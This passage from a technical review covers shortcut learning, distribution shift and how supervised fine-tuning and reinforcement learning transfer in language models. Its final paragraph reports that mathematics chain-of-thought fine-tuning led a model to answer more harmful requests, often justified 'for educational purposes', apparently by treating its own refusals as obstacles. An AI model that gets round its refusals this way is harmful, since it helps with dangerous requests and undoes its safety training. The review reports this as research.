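| VLCS | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | 65.5% | 67.5% |

This table compares training methods under unequal conditions. Most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the 18-layer ResNet-18, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned the 50-layer ResNet-50 and added data augmentation. The larger network fits the underfitting account, since a more capable learner did better on new domains without any penalty for domain differences. Augmentation is harder to classify because random colour changes, for example, may help a network learn shape, but they also make colour less useful as a shortcut.

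The comparison within DomainBed is fairer because all the methods used the same networks and augmentation. However, the chest X-ray experiments showed that specialized methods may improve little on ERM even when a shortcut is present. Gouk and colleagues' experiments suggest that differences in complexity explain much of the variation between methods.

### Inverse relations on real data

Keeping only the models with the best held-out source accuracy can also hide a trade-off, because it discards models that are less accurate on the source but more accurate on the target. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that this is why earlier studies rarely found source and target accuracy moving in opposite directions.

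In one study on Camelyon17, researchers started with ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten seeds and one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM classifiers. For nearly every network, the classifiers derived from it tended to have lower target accuracy when their source accuracy was higher. The differences in source accuracy were small, and the pattern was often visible only on close inspection.

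To cover a wider range, the researchers trained groups of 24 classifiers together on the same frozen features. Besides the usual loss, they minimized

$$\sum_x\sum_{i<j}\nabla g_i(x)\cdot\nabla g_j(x),$$

where $\nabla g_i(x)$ measures how strongly classifier $i$'s highest score responds to each feature of image $x$. The sum is large when two classifiers respond to the same features, so minimizing it pushes them to use different ones. Among these classifiers, target accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell. The classifiers with the highest target accuracy did not have the highest source accuracy.

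The worked example produced the same shape, but this data had no planted shortcut. To show how earlier studies could have missed this pattern, Teney and colleagues pooled the ERM classifiers from all ten networks and kept only those trained for ten epochs. These classifiers had similar source accuracies but very different target accuracies, so their points formed a vertical line. Wenzel and colleagues had earlier found the same vertical line on Camelyon17 and reported no trade-off on any dataset.

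Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between source and target accuracy, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets. One was WildTime-arXiv, which tests models on data from later periods. Another was Waterbirds, which has a planted shortcut, so a trade-off there is weak evidence about natural data. On both, the epoch with the best source accuracy was often not the one with the best target accuracy. The trade-off also appeared between training methods. Some of those methods adjust for differences in label frequency, which can raise accuracy in one domain and lower it in the other without affecting any shortcut. However, such adjustments cannot explain the trade-off within a single ERM run.

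The pattern may depend on how much the domains differ. Teney and colleagues examined results published by Gokhale and colleagues and found an inverse relation between in-domain and out-of-domain performance on three natural language inference benchmarks with severe shifts, but a positive relation on question answering, where the shifts were milder. This may help explain why fitting the source more closely helped small models on question answering, while models that did well on MultiNLI could still fail on HANS.

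*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant "nuisance" features can be sufficient to produce an inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. A model can use these features to fit noise in the training data, and they then add errors when their distribution changes. Shortcuts can contribute by overshadowing the core feature, but an inverse relation alone does not prove that a shortcut is responsible.

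The trade-off may be avoidable even when source and target accuracy are inversely related. Methods that add knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest source accuracy and the highest target accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments on Camelyon17.

### Searching for examples that reverse the trend

Even if the line rises for a target domain as a whole, the trend could run the other way on a group of examples within it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly.

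OODSelect gives each target example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. If $z_{ij}$ is 1 when model $i$ is right about example $j$ and 0 otherwise, the model's accuracy on the selected examples is

$$b_i(s)=\frac{\sum_j s_j z_{ij}}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

For a chosen number of examples $S$, the method adjusts the weights to minimize

$$\text{corr}\left(\Phi^{-1}(a_i),\Phi^{-1}(b_i(s))\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

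where $a_i$ is the source accuracy of model $i$. The first term looks for examples on which models with better source accuracy do worse, and the second keeps the selection near the chosen size. The researchers used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among selections, and the remaining 20% to measure the final correlation.

For each target, the table gives the largest selection with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few extreme models can affect it strongly. Rank correlation uses only the models' order.

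| Target | Share of target selected | Pearson, all examples | Pearson, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
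| PACS | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions are the same with rank correlation. That holds for most of these selections, but the correlation changes sign for PACS and for hospital 5, so a few unusual models may have produced the negative Pearson correlation there. The evidence is much stronger for the chest X-rays, where a selection of 30,000 images, 42% of the target, had a correlation of −0.99 by both measures.

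### Could the selection create the pattern?

A search through thousands of examples will find some on which better models do worse by chance. Testing the selected examples on separate models guards against this, because a coincidence in the first group of models should not recur in the second. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was weaker but still negative when the two groups came from different architecture families, so the result does not depend entirely on using similar networks. Randomly chosen examples usually gave positive correlations.

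These checks show that the pattern is systematic, but the size of a selection can still overstate how many examples contribute to it. Suppose a target has 100 examples. Between the weakest and strongest models, average accuracy rises by 40 points on 23 of them, stays the same on 67 and falls by 10 points on the other 10. Accuracy on the full target rises by 8.2 points. If OODSelect removes the 23 examples that improve, accuracy on the remaining 77 falls by 1.3 points. The method has then found an inverse relation across 77 examples, although only 10 of them contribute to it. The correlation could still be close to −1, because correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep.

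Wrong labels could also produce an inverse relation. In a task with two labels, a model that is right 70% of the time will match about 30% of incorrect labels, while a model that is right 90% of the time will match only about 10%. The better model therefore appears to do worse on mislabelled examples. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to rule out such effects by selecting the examples that the most models got wrong, which usually gave correlations near zero. This control is weak for small selections, because there is little variation to correlate if almost every model gets every example wrong. Some larger selections did give negative correlations, such as −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays.

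A more informative test used vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, without training them on the source domains. Their accuracy on the source correlated positively with their accuracy on the selected images, with coefficients between 0.62 and 1.00. If wrong labels were the main cause of the inverse relation, vision-language models that did better on the source should also have done worse on the selected images. The positive correlation therefore suggests that training on the source contributed to the inverse relation, as the overfitting account predicts. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that some vision-language models may have seen these public datasets in training, and they do not treat the result as evidence that such models resist shortcuts.

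The shortcuts are also difficult to identify. In the chest X-rays, conditions affecting the lining of the lungs were somewhat more common in the selected images (68%) than in the full target (61%). The share of images without any finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so the method had not just picked out one label. In other datasets, automatically generated descriptions of the selected photographs, such as "motion blur" and "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent and did not identify a feature that predicted the label.

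Running the same selection on held-out source data would be a useful further check. If the groups there were equally large, the cause would be ordinary differences in which examples each model classifies correctly. For example, one model might have higher overall accuracy but do worse on blurred images in both domains. Groups that appeared only in the target would be better evidence of source-domain overfitting.

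### Benchmarks that cannot reveal a shortcut

A benchmark may also show a rising line because its target preserves the source's correlations. The table shows the results of the worked example if the shortcut matches the label 90% of the time in the target instead of 10%.

| Rule | Source accuracy | Original target | Target that preserves the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature on 70% of inputs, guess on the rest | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
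| Core feature on all inputs | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Core feature on 70% of inputs, shortcut on the rest | 88% | 62.5% | 86.5% |
| Shortcut on all inputs | 95% | 10% | 90% |

In the new target, every gain in source accuracy comes with a gain in target accuracy. A researcher who tested only on this target would conclude that fitting the source better always helps, and a method that removed the second feature would appear harmful. Yet the rule with the highest score would fail badly if the correlation reversed elsewhere. The second feature still predicts the label in this target, so it is not a shortcut here under the definitions used in this report, and the benchmark does not test what happens when the feature stops predicting the label.

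For reasons like this, some researchers doubt that benchmarks with a strong rising line can test whether a method removes shortcuts. Salaudeen and colleagues cite another 2025 paper, *Are domain generalization benchmarks with accuracy on the line misspecified?*, whose theoretical analysis suggests prioritizing datasets without such a line. This would make tests of shortcut removal more sensitive, but the benchmarks would be less representative if most real shifts produce a line. Benchmarks chosen this way could not show how often overfitting causes poor transfer.

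Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared predictors that used only causal features with predictors that used all available features, and found that using all features gave better results in new domains. A feature can remain useful without causing the label. For instance, a symptom does not cause a disease, but it may predict the disease at every hospital. Removing all non-causal features to prevent overfitting can therefore cause underfitting, because it discards information that transfers. The finding would not hold in a domain where the non-causal features became misleading.

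### Pretraining as a confounder

Models in these comparisons often differ in their pretraining as well as in how well they fit the source. Better pretraining can raise both source and target accuracy, so the two could rise together across models even if further training on the source reduced target accuracy for each model.

Suppose that between an early point in fine-tuning and the end, one model's source accuracy rises from 90% to 92% while its target accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. A second model with better pretraining goes from 94% to 96% on the source and from 88% to 86% on the target. Across the two models, higher source accuracy goes with higher target accuracy, but within each model, fitting the source more closely lowers target accuracy by 2 points. A plot of only the final models would show the upward trend across models and miss the decline within each one.

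Models trained only on the source also followed the lines that Miller and colleagues found, so pretraining cannot explain all of those lines. To test the effect of pretraining, Miller and colleagues compared networks trained from random weights with networks pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, pretraining raised both accuracies but left the models on the same line. On iWildCam, the pretrained models followed a different line, which also depended on the strength of weight decay during fine-tuning. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints may have prepared models for new camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly overhead.

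They also tested ImageNet models on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning, which is possible because ImageNet includes the CIFAR-10 classes. These models had a smaller gap between CIFAR-10 and its reproductions than models trained on CIFAR-10. Because their training had not fitted them to CIFAR-10's particular patterns, this result supports the view that training on the source causes part of the gap. But some of the gap remained, so the new images also seem to be harder for current models, even though people do about equally well on both sets.

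Fine-tuning can remove this advantage. Andreassen and colleagues, as discussed by Teney and colleagues, reported that pretrained models lie above the line early in fine-tuning but return to it by the end. A model can return to the line without losing target accuracy if its source accuracy rises faster than its target accuracy. This loss of effective robustness is therefore weaker evidence of overfitting than a fall in target accuracy.

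The benefit of pretraining may depend on why a model fails. Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) distinguish failures of extrapolation, which pretraining can help with, from failures caused by biases in the source data, which it does not fix. New camera positions in iWildCam may require extrapolation. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are a bias, and pretrained networks still relied on them. But pretraining can help even with a biased source if the data contain some examples that go against the bias, as Tu and colleagues found on HANS.

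## Fine-tuning large language models

A pretrained language model can do many tasks to some degree before fine-tuning. Developers often train it further on one kind of task, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions, and then test it on others, such as programming or science questions. Mathematics is then the source domain and the other subjects are targets. This uses the terms more loosely than the earlier definitions do, because source and target no longer share a set of labels and the model has probably seen text about every target in pretraining. The same dispute arises, because poor transfer from mathematics to programming could come from overfitting or underfitting the source.

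Since the model could already do some of the target tasks, a third possible explanation is that fine-tuning damaged its existing abilities.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Researchers have mostly argued about this by comparing two ways of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce a reference answer $y^*$ to a question $x$. Training minimizes

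$$-\log \pi(y^*\mid x),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program rewards them, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Most of the studies below use GRPO, a form of RL that samples a group of answers to each question and gives answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

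$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one a weight of −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they provide no signal, so researchers often start RL from a model that has had a little SFT.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) summarized the overfitting view in the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, General Points, the model is shown four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in testing, and the prompt states the new values. Models trained with SFT did well under the training rule but often failed under the new one, while models trained with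 SFT and then RL did better under the new rule. The researchers found a similar pattern in tasks with images.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning (RL) with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary mathematics training. Models tuned with RL also improved on other subjects, including tasks that need little reasoning, while models tuned with SFT often got worse at those tasks.

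Both studies compare models after a particular amount of training on particular data, so weak transfer after SFT could come from imitation itself, from the examples the model imitated, or from stopping training too soon.

### The dip and the recovery

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training had stopped too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on 20,480 mathematics problems. The larger Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with a correct final answer. Each solution began with a long *chain of thought*, in which the larger model tried approaches, checked its work and sometimes backtracked.

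They first trained for one epoch (80 updates), then ran a separate eight-epoch training (640 updates). The table gives accuracy in percent, and the eight-epoch figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Test | Untuned | One-epoch run | Eight-epoch run: 20 updates | 80 updates | 320 updates | 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 90.5 | 68.2 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
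| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 44.3 | 24.3 | 48.3 | 61.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 42.2 | 15.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.8 | 44.6 | 29.3 | 46.1 | 60.0 | 63.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 69.3 | 40.8 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 54.3 | 35.6 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 68.4 |

Training for one epoch reproduced the weak transfer. Scores rose by 30 points on competition mathematics but only 3 on science, and fell by 10 on instruction following. (The paper gives the untuned science score as 41.8% in most places but 44.1% in one, which would make the science gain negligible.) In the longer training run, scores on the target tests fell sharply in the first 20 updates, then recovered and finished above those of the untuned model on every test in the table.

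After the first epoch, scores in mathematics and the other subjects rose together, as the underfitting account predicts. The choice of mathematics test affects whether the model still appears to be learning. MATH500 scores rose only 0.4 points between updates 320 and 640, so a researcher watching that test alone might have stopped at 320 and missed gains of 3.4 points in science and 2.5 in instruction following. Scores on the harder AIME24 rose by almost 5 points over the same period, which showed that the model was still learning its source domain.

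The early dip needs a separate explanation, because many of the errors at this stage were probably unfinished answers. After 20 updates, the model's average answer to a science question had grown from about 1,000 tokens to about 23,000. The researchers cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, and a response cut off before it states an answer gets no credit. The model had learned to imitate the length of the training solutions before it could use a long solution to reach a conclusion. By the end of training, its science answers averaged 9,000 tokens. Accuracy on finished answers alone would show how much of the dip came from the cut-off.

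To find out why longer training helped, Ren and colleagues compared three runs of 640 updates each.

| Distinct problems | Epochs | Problems per update | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 256 | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| 2,500 | 8 | 32 | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 32 | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |

The runs in the last two rows processed the same total number of examples, but the model that saw 2,500 problems eight times did better on both the source and the targets than the model that saw 20,000 problems once. If classical overfitting had been the main problem, repeating the small dataset should have done worse. This suggests that one pass is too little to learn from solutions this long, even with many updates. More variety still helped when each problem appeared eight times, since training on 20,000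 problems then gave better results than training on 2,500, though the larger run also processed eight times as many examples.

Much of the gain from training carried over between mathematics and programming. After the same amount of training on programming problems, the model scored 60.3% on AIME24, a gain nearly nine tenths as large as the one from mathematics training. On LiveCodeBench, mathematics training produced about six tenths of the gain from programming training. Replacing the solutions with ones written by another large model, DeepSeek-R1, gave similar results.

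Instruction following did not recover fully in every model. Granite-4.1-8B rose from 31.6% to 50.2% in science, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. InternLM2.5-20B also improved in science and programming but lost 4 points on IFEval. Both models trained for the full eight epochs, and Granite's IFEval score was still rising when training stopped, so it might have recovered further with more training.

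Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported a related pattern in *Through the Valley*. Training on a small set of long chains of thought made models' answers longer and lowered their accuracy in mathematics. Larger sets reversed the drop in accuracy, especially in larger models. Because they tested only mathematics, their work is evidence that accuracy dips and recovers on the source domain, but not for transfer to other subjects.

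### Weaker models and poorer solutions

The recovery depended on the model. Ren and colleagues gave four Qwen3 models the same eight-epoch training. Each cell shows accuracy before and after.

| Parameters | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 5.7% → 5.0% | 9.1% → 7.0% | 14.3% → 9.4% | 35.0% → 33.7% |
| 4 billion | 11.0% → 30.7% | 20.6% → 24.4% | 14.6% → 37.9% | 49.2% → 47.7% |
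| 8 billion | 12.0% → 47.7% | 29.1% → 31.0% | 37.5% → 48.5% | 54.8% → 56.6% |
| 14 billion | 14.7% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 55.1% | 41.8% → 63.3% | 64.2% → 68.9% |

The smallest model did not improve at mathematics and mostly did not transfer, which is consistent with underfitting caused by limited capacity. The paper describes the model's gains as marginal or negative on all tests, but its MMLU-Pro score rose from 22.0% to 33.7%. After training, its science answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens, close to the length limit. In one example, the model found the right candidates for a number problem early, then repeated the same check until it reached the limit.

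GPQA-Diamond offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. The two smallest untuned models in the table scored about 14%, which means they often failed to give a usable answer. Part of the 4-billion-parameter model's 23-point gain must therefore come from learning to give one, rather than from better reasoning.

In a further run, the researchers trained the smallest model on only the final written solutions, without the chains of thought. Its mathematics scores hardly changed (58.9% to 59.5% on MATH500, and 5.7% before and after on AIME24), but its science score rose from 14.3% to 27.1%, which is about the level of guessing. Target performance can therefore improve with little change in source performance and without any transfer of mathematical or scientific skill.

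The quality of the solutions also mattered. In a comparison without chains of thought, the 14-billion-parameter model was trained on either Qwen3-32B's final solutions or human solutions to the same problems from the NuminaMath collection. Many of the human solutions are short, and some skip steps.

| Training solutions | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
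| Final solutions by Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Training on the human solutions lowered all four scores, and they had not recovered after eight epochs. A researcher who used only this dataset would conclude that SFT harms other abilities regardless of how long training lasts. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to quality, but a model from the student's model family wrote the better set, so its style was probably also closer to the student's own. Training on complete, careful human solutions would help separate the effects of quality and authorship.

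The most surprising training set came from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge. Training on long solutions to Countdown puzzles raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 14.7% to 41.7% on AIME24 and from 41.8% to 53.0% in science. Training on the final solutions to real mathematics problems, without chains of thought, had raised its AIME24 score only to 17.0%. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out much weaker at mathematics, gained less than a point on either mathematics test from training on the same puzzles.

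Searching, checking and backtracking therefore seem to transfer, at least in a model that already has the relevant knowledge. But the puzzles may mainly have prompted the model to use problem-solving habits it had acquired in pretraining, and this confounder also complicated the comparisons across many models.

### Overfitting after longer training

To find the point at which training goes too far, Ren and colleagues also doubled its length to 16 epochs (1,280 updates) under three schedules. When the learning rate (the size of each update) shrank gradually to zero, as in the main experiment, scores held steady or improved.

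With a doubled, constant learning rate, performance fell sharply late in training. Between updates 320 and 1,280, accuracy dropped from 56.7% to 37.0% on AIME24, from 51.3% to 30.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 63.9% to 49.5% on IFEval. The model ended up worse than the untuned model at programming and instruction following, and its answers grew long again. Because accuracy fell on competition mathematics as well as on the target domains, this looks like classical overfitting or unstable training. It does not support the view that the model had learned something useful only for mathematics.

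The run that held the original learning rate constant may have overfit the source domain. Its IFEval accuracy fell from 67.0% at update 800 to 60.9% at the end, below the untuned model's 64.2%, while both mathematics scores rose slightly. However, this decline appeared on one test in one run, and IFEval scores had varied by two or three points between seeds in the main experiment. If the decline is real, either source-domain overfitting or forgetting could explain it.

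### Prompts that never change

The failure on General Points is different because longer training makes it worse. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated Chu and colleagues' experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Every training prompt included the instruction to answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right". Some test prompts used new names for the moves, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

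Success with the new names usually rose briefly during training and then fell to almost zero, while success with the original names stayed high. The overfitting account predicts this pattern. To check what the models had learned, the researchers built a "fake" version of the test in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the program accepted only the original words. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on answers alone, succeeded in 93% of these games because it had learned to find good moves and to ignore the part of the prompt that named them.

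Like the planted pixel in the handwritten-digit experiment, the fixed vocabulary is a shortcut that works on every training example, so fitting the source domain more closely could not stop the model from relying on it.

Lin and colleagues then varied the prompts, assigning four random words to the four moves in each training example. In other runs, they added worked reasoning to the training answers. The table gives the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B in Sokoban. Training used a small grid with one box, and the harder tests used two boxes on the same grid or a larger one.

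| Training | Original names | Letters as names | Random symbols as names | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 19% | 93% |
| Varied prompts | 91% | 92% | 84% | 33% | 9% | 0% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 73% | 22% | 57% | 28% | 3% |
| Varied prompts and worked reasoning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 58% | 40% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 76% | 55% | 36% | 10% | 0% |

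Varied prompts removed the failure on renamed moves without a change to the SFT objective, but they did not help with harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped on puzzles with two boxes. The answers-only model lacked a method for planning around a second box, despite its 98% accuracy on the source puzzles. However, worked reasoning alone lowered success on a larger grid with one box from 64% to 53%.

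In General Points, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on answers alone, solved 71% of source problems but none in which face cards counted as 5. It scored 68% on the fake test, so it had kept the training rule. Qwen2.5-7B solved 61% of source problems and 23% of those with the new value, but scored only 1% on the fake test, so keeping the training rule does not explain its errors. Underfitting probably contributed, since the model still failed 39% of source problems.

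Varied prompts raised Llama's success from 0% to 64% when face cards counted as 5, but Llama reached only 10% when face cards counted as 12, a number it had never had to calculate with. Worked reasoning raised success in the second case to 83%. It also raised source accuracy from 71% to 96%, so in this task the improvement on new problems came with a much better fit to the source, as the underfitting account predicts.

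The study's comparison with RL is less reliable than its test for the shortcut. For every method, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions, so the choice used information about the target. The worked reasoning also came from a model that they had first trained with RL on the same task. The results therefore show that a model can learn a transferable method by imitation, but RL had helped to produce that method. RL also still did better in one condition, where Llama had to use five cards instead of four (37% against 23%).

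In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also attribute part of the gap between RL and SFT to the data. They report that the source and mix of SFT examples can change the gap substantially.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) give contrary evidence in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*. They built a benchmark covering mathematics, science, programming and tasks that need little reasoning. It tests five skills separately: calculation, listing all possible cases, simulating a process step by step, recalling facts, and finding errors in a solution. For the largest model, they used the 14-billion-parameter SFT and RL checkpoints released by Huan and colleagues.

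RL's results were more even across the skills than those of SFT, which produced large gains in some and losses in others. In the 4-billion-parameter model, SFT roughly tripled the baseline score for finding errors in mathematics, but the scores for simulation and listing cases fell below the baseline. On tasks that need little reasoning, SFT's gains and losses were again more uneven than RL's.

Bai and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to surface patterns. But the 14-billion-parameter SFT model also fell below the baseline in its source domain, mathematics, where it did worse on calculation, simulation and fact recall. A model that had learned patterns useful only in its source domain should still do well there. The losses are more consistent with incomplete or damaging training, and a model with an even profile does not necessarily perform well.

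Short training may explain some of the difference. The SFT recipe used 47,000 problems for 1.5 epochs, or about 138 updates. After 160 updates in the eight-epoch run of Ren and colleagues, IFEval accuracy was 61.7%, still below that of the untuned model, but accuracy in mathematics, programming and science was well above the untuned model's. The runs used different data and schedules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that short training could explain losses on general tasks more easily than losses in mathematics. Testing the same five skills throughout a longer run would show whether short training is the cause.

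Bai and colleagues also found that SFT on long chains of thought produced a more even profile than SFT on short solutions, especially in physics, which was outside the training domain. This finding agrees with the studies that defend SFT.

Ren and colleagues compared SFT and RL using the same starting model, mathematics questions and number of updates. SFT reached 66.0% on AIME24 and 63.3% in science, while the better of two RL runs on those tests reached 19.7% and 51.2%. This does not establish that SFT transfers better, because SFT learned from a larger model's solutions while RL received only rewards, and the researchers did not equalize the amount of computation. RL may have been the undertrained method, since it improved by only 5 points on AIME24, though it still gained more than 9 points in science.

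*Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure* (Berger, Bergau and colleagues, 2025) found that RL can also improve a benchmark score at the expense of transfer. The researchers trained MedGemma-4B, a model that reads images and text, to list the findings in a chest X-ray. They used SFT on 2,000 images with written reasoning, then RL on 1,000 more images. They tested the model on images from two other institutions, in the CheXpert and NIH collections, and measured macro-F1, which balances missed findings against false alarms and weights each type of finding equally.

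RL raised the CheXpert score by 23%, to 0.346, and lowered the NIH score by 19%. SFT alone had improved the NIH score. If RL protected models from overfitting in general, it should have raised the NIH score and lowered the CheXpert score.

The labels may be the cause. The training images were labelled with the CheXpert list of findings, and RL rewarded the model for matching those labels. A different automatic process labelled the NIH images, without CheXpert's category for uncertain findings. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the model read both sets of images equally well, as with the pneumonia labels in Zech and colleagues' hospital data. The tests were also small, with 518 and 488 cases.

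### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can also reduce target accuracy by disrupting what the model learned in pretraining. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) described one mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. When a pretrained network starts fine-tuning with a new, random classifier head, the first updates change its features for source inputs to suit a poor head. Its features for unfamiliar inputs change much less, so the finished head suits them poorly. Training the head alone first, and then the whole network, reduced the damage. Language models usually keep their original output layer during fine-tuning, so this mechanism does not apply to them directly, but their pretrained abilities can still deteriorate.

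Recent work attributes RL's advantage over SFT to less forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that SFT caused more forgetting than RL and moved the model's output probabilities further from their starting values. Because RL trains on answers the model already tends to give, it tends to change the rest of the model's behaviour less. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for training on a model's own outputs in *Retaining by Doing*. If this is right, RL-trained models may score better on a target domain because they forget less, even if they learned nothing more transferable from the source.

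The baseline is the untuned model's score on the same target. A model that has underfitted its source may fail to improve on the target, but it need not get worse. A score below the baseline means that something has changed for the worse. An overall score can also hide forgetting. If the untuned model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the tuned model answers 62, the tuned model may have corrected 12 wrong answers but missed 10 questions the untuned model got right. Comparing answers question by question would reveal these losses, and running the untuned model twice would show how many to expect by chance.

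A model can score below its starting point and still have the ability being tested. In Ren and colleagues' main experiment, IFEval accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.6% and then rose to 68.4%, although the training data contained only mathematics. Mathematics solutions are unlikely to have retaught the model to follow instructions from scratch. The ability had probably survived but been hidden by very long, unfinished answers. Further training on the source domain therefore helps to distinguish the causes, because it should reverse a loss caused by incomplete learning and deepen one caused by forgetting or a shortcut.

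Wrong answers can help distinguish a shortcut from forgetting. On the fake Sokoban test, the errors were exactly those the training rule would produce. Simply losing the ability to follow instructions would not explain why the model chose good moves under their old names. The two causes can overlap, though. Lin and colleagues found that most answers followed the new names early in training and few did later, so the models had stopped using an ability they once had. Penalties that kept the tuned model close to the original gave better results than training with answers alone, but helped less than varied prompts did. If forgetting had been the whole problem, the penalties should have worked better.

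Ren and colleagues tested how fine-tuning on mathematics affects safety by measuring how often models gave fully harmful answers to 300 harmful requests. The rate was 20.0% for the untuned 14-billion-parameter model, 23.3% after training on final mathematics solutions, and 53.7% after training on the same solutions with their chains of thought. The problems and final answers were identical, so the chains of thought must account for most of the increase. After training with chains of thought, 67.3% of responses contained justifications such as "for educational purposes", up from 6.3% before, by an automatic count of set phrases. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles and treated its own refusals as obstacles. If so, the model became less safe because a pattern from the source domain transferred too well.
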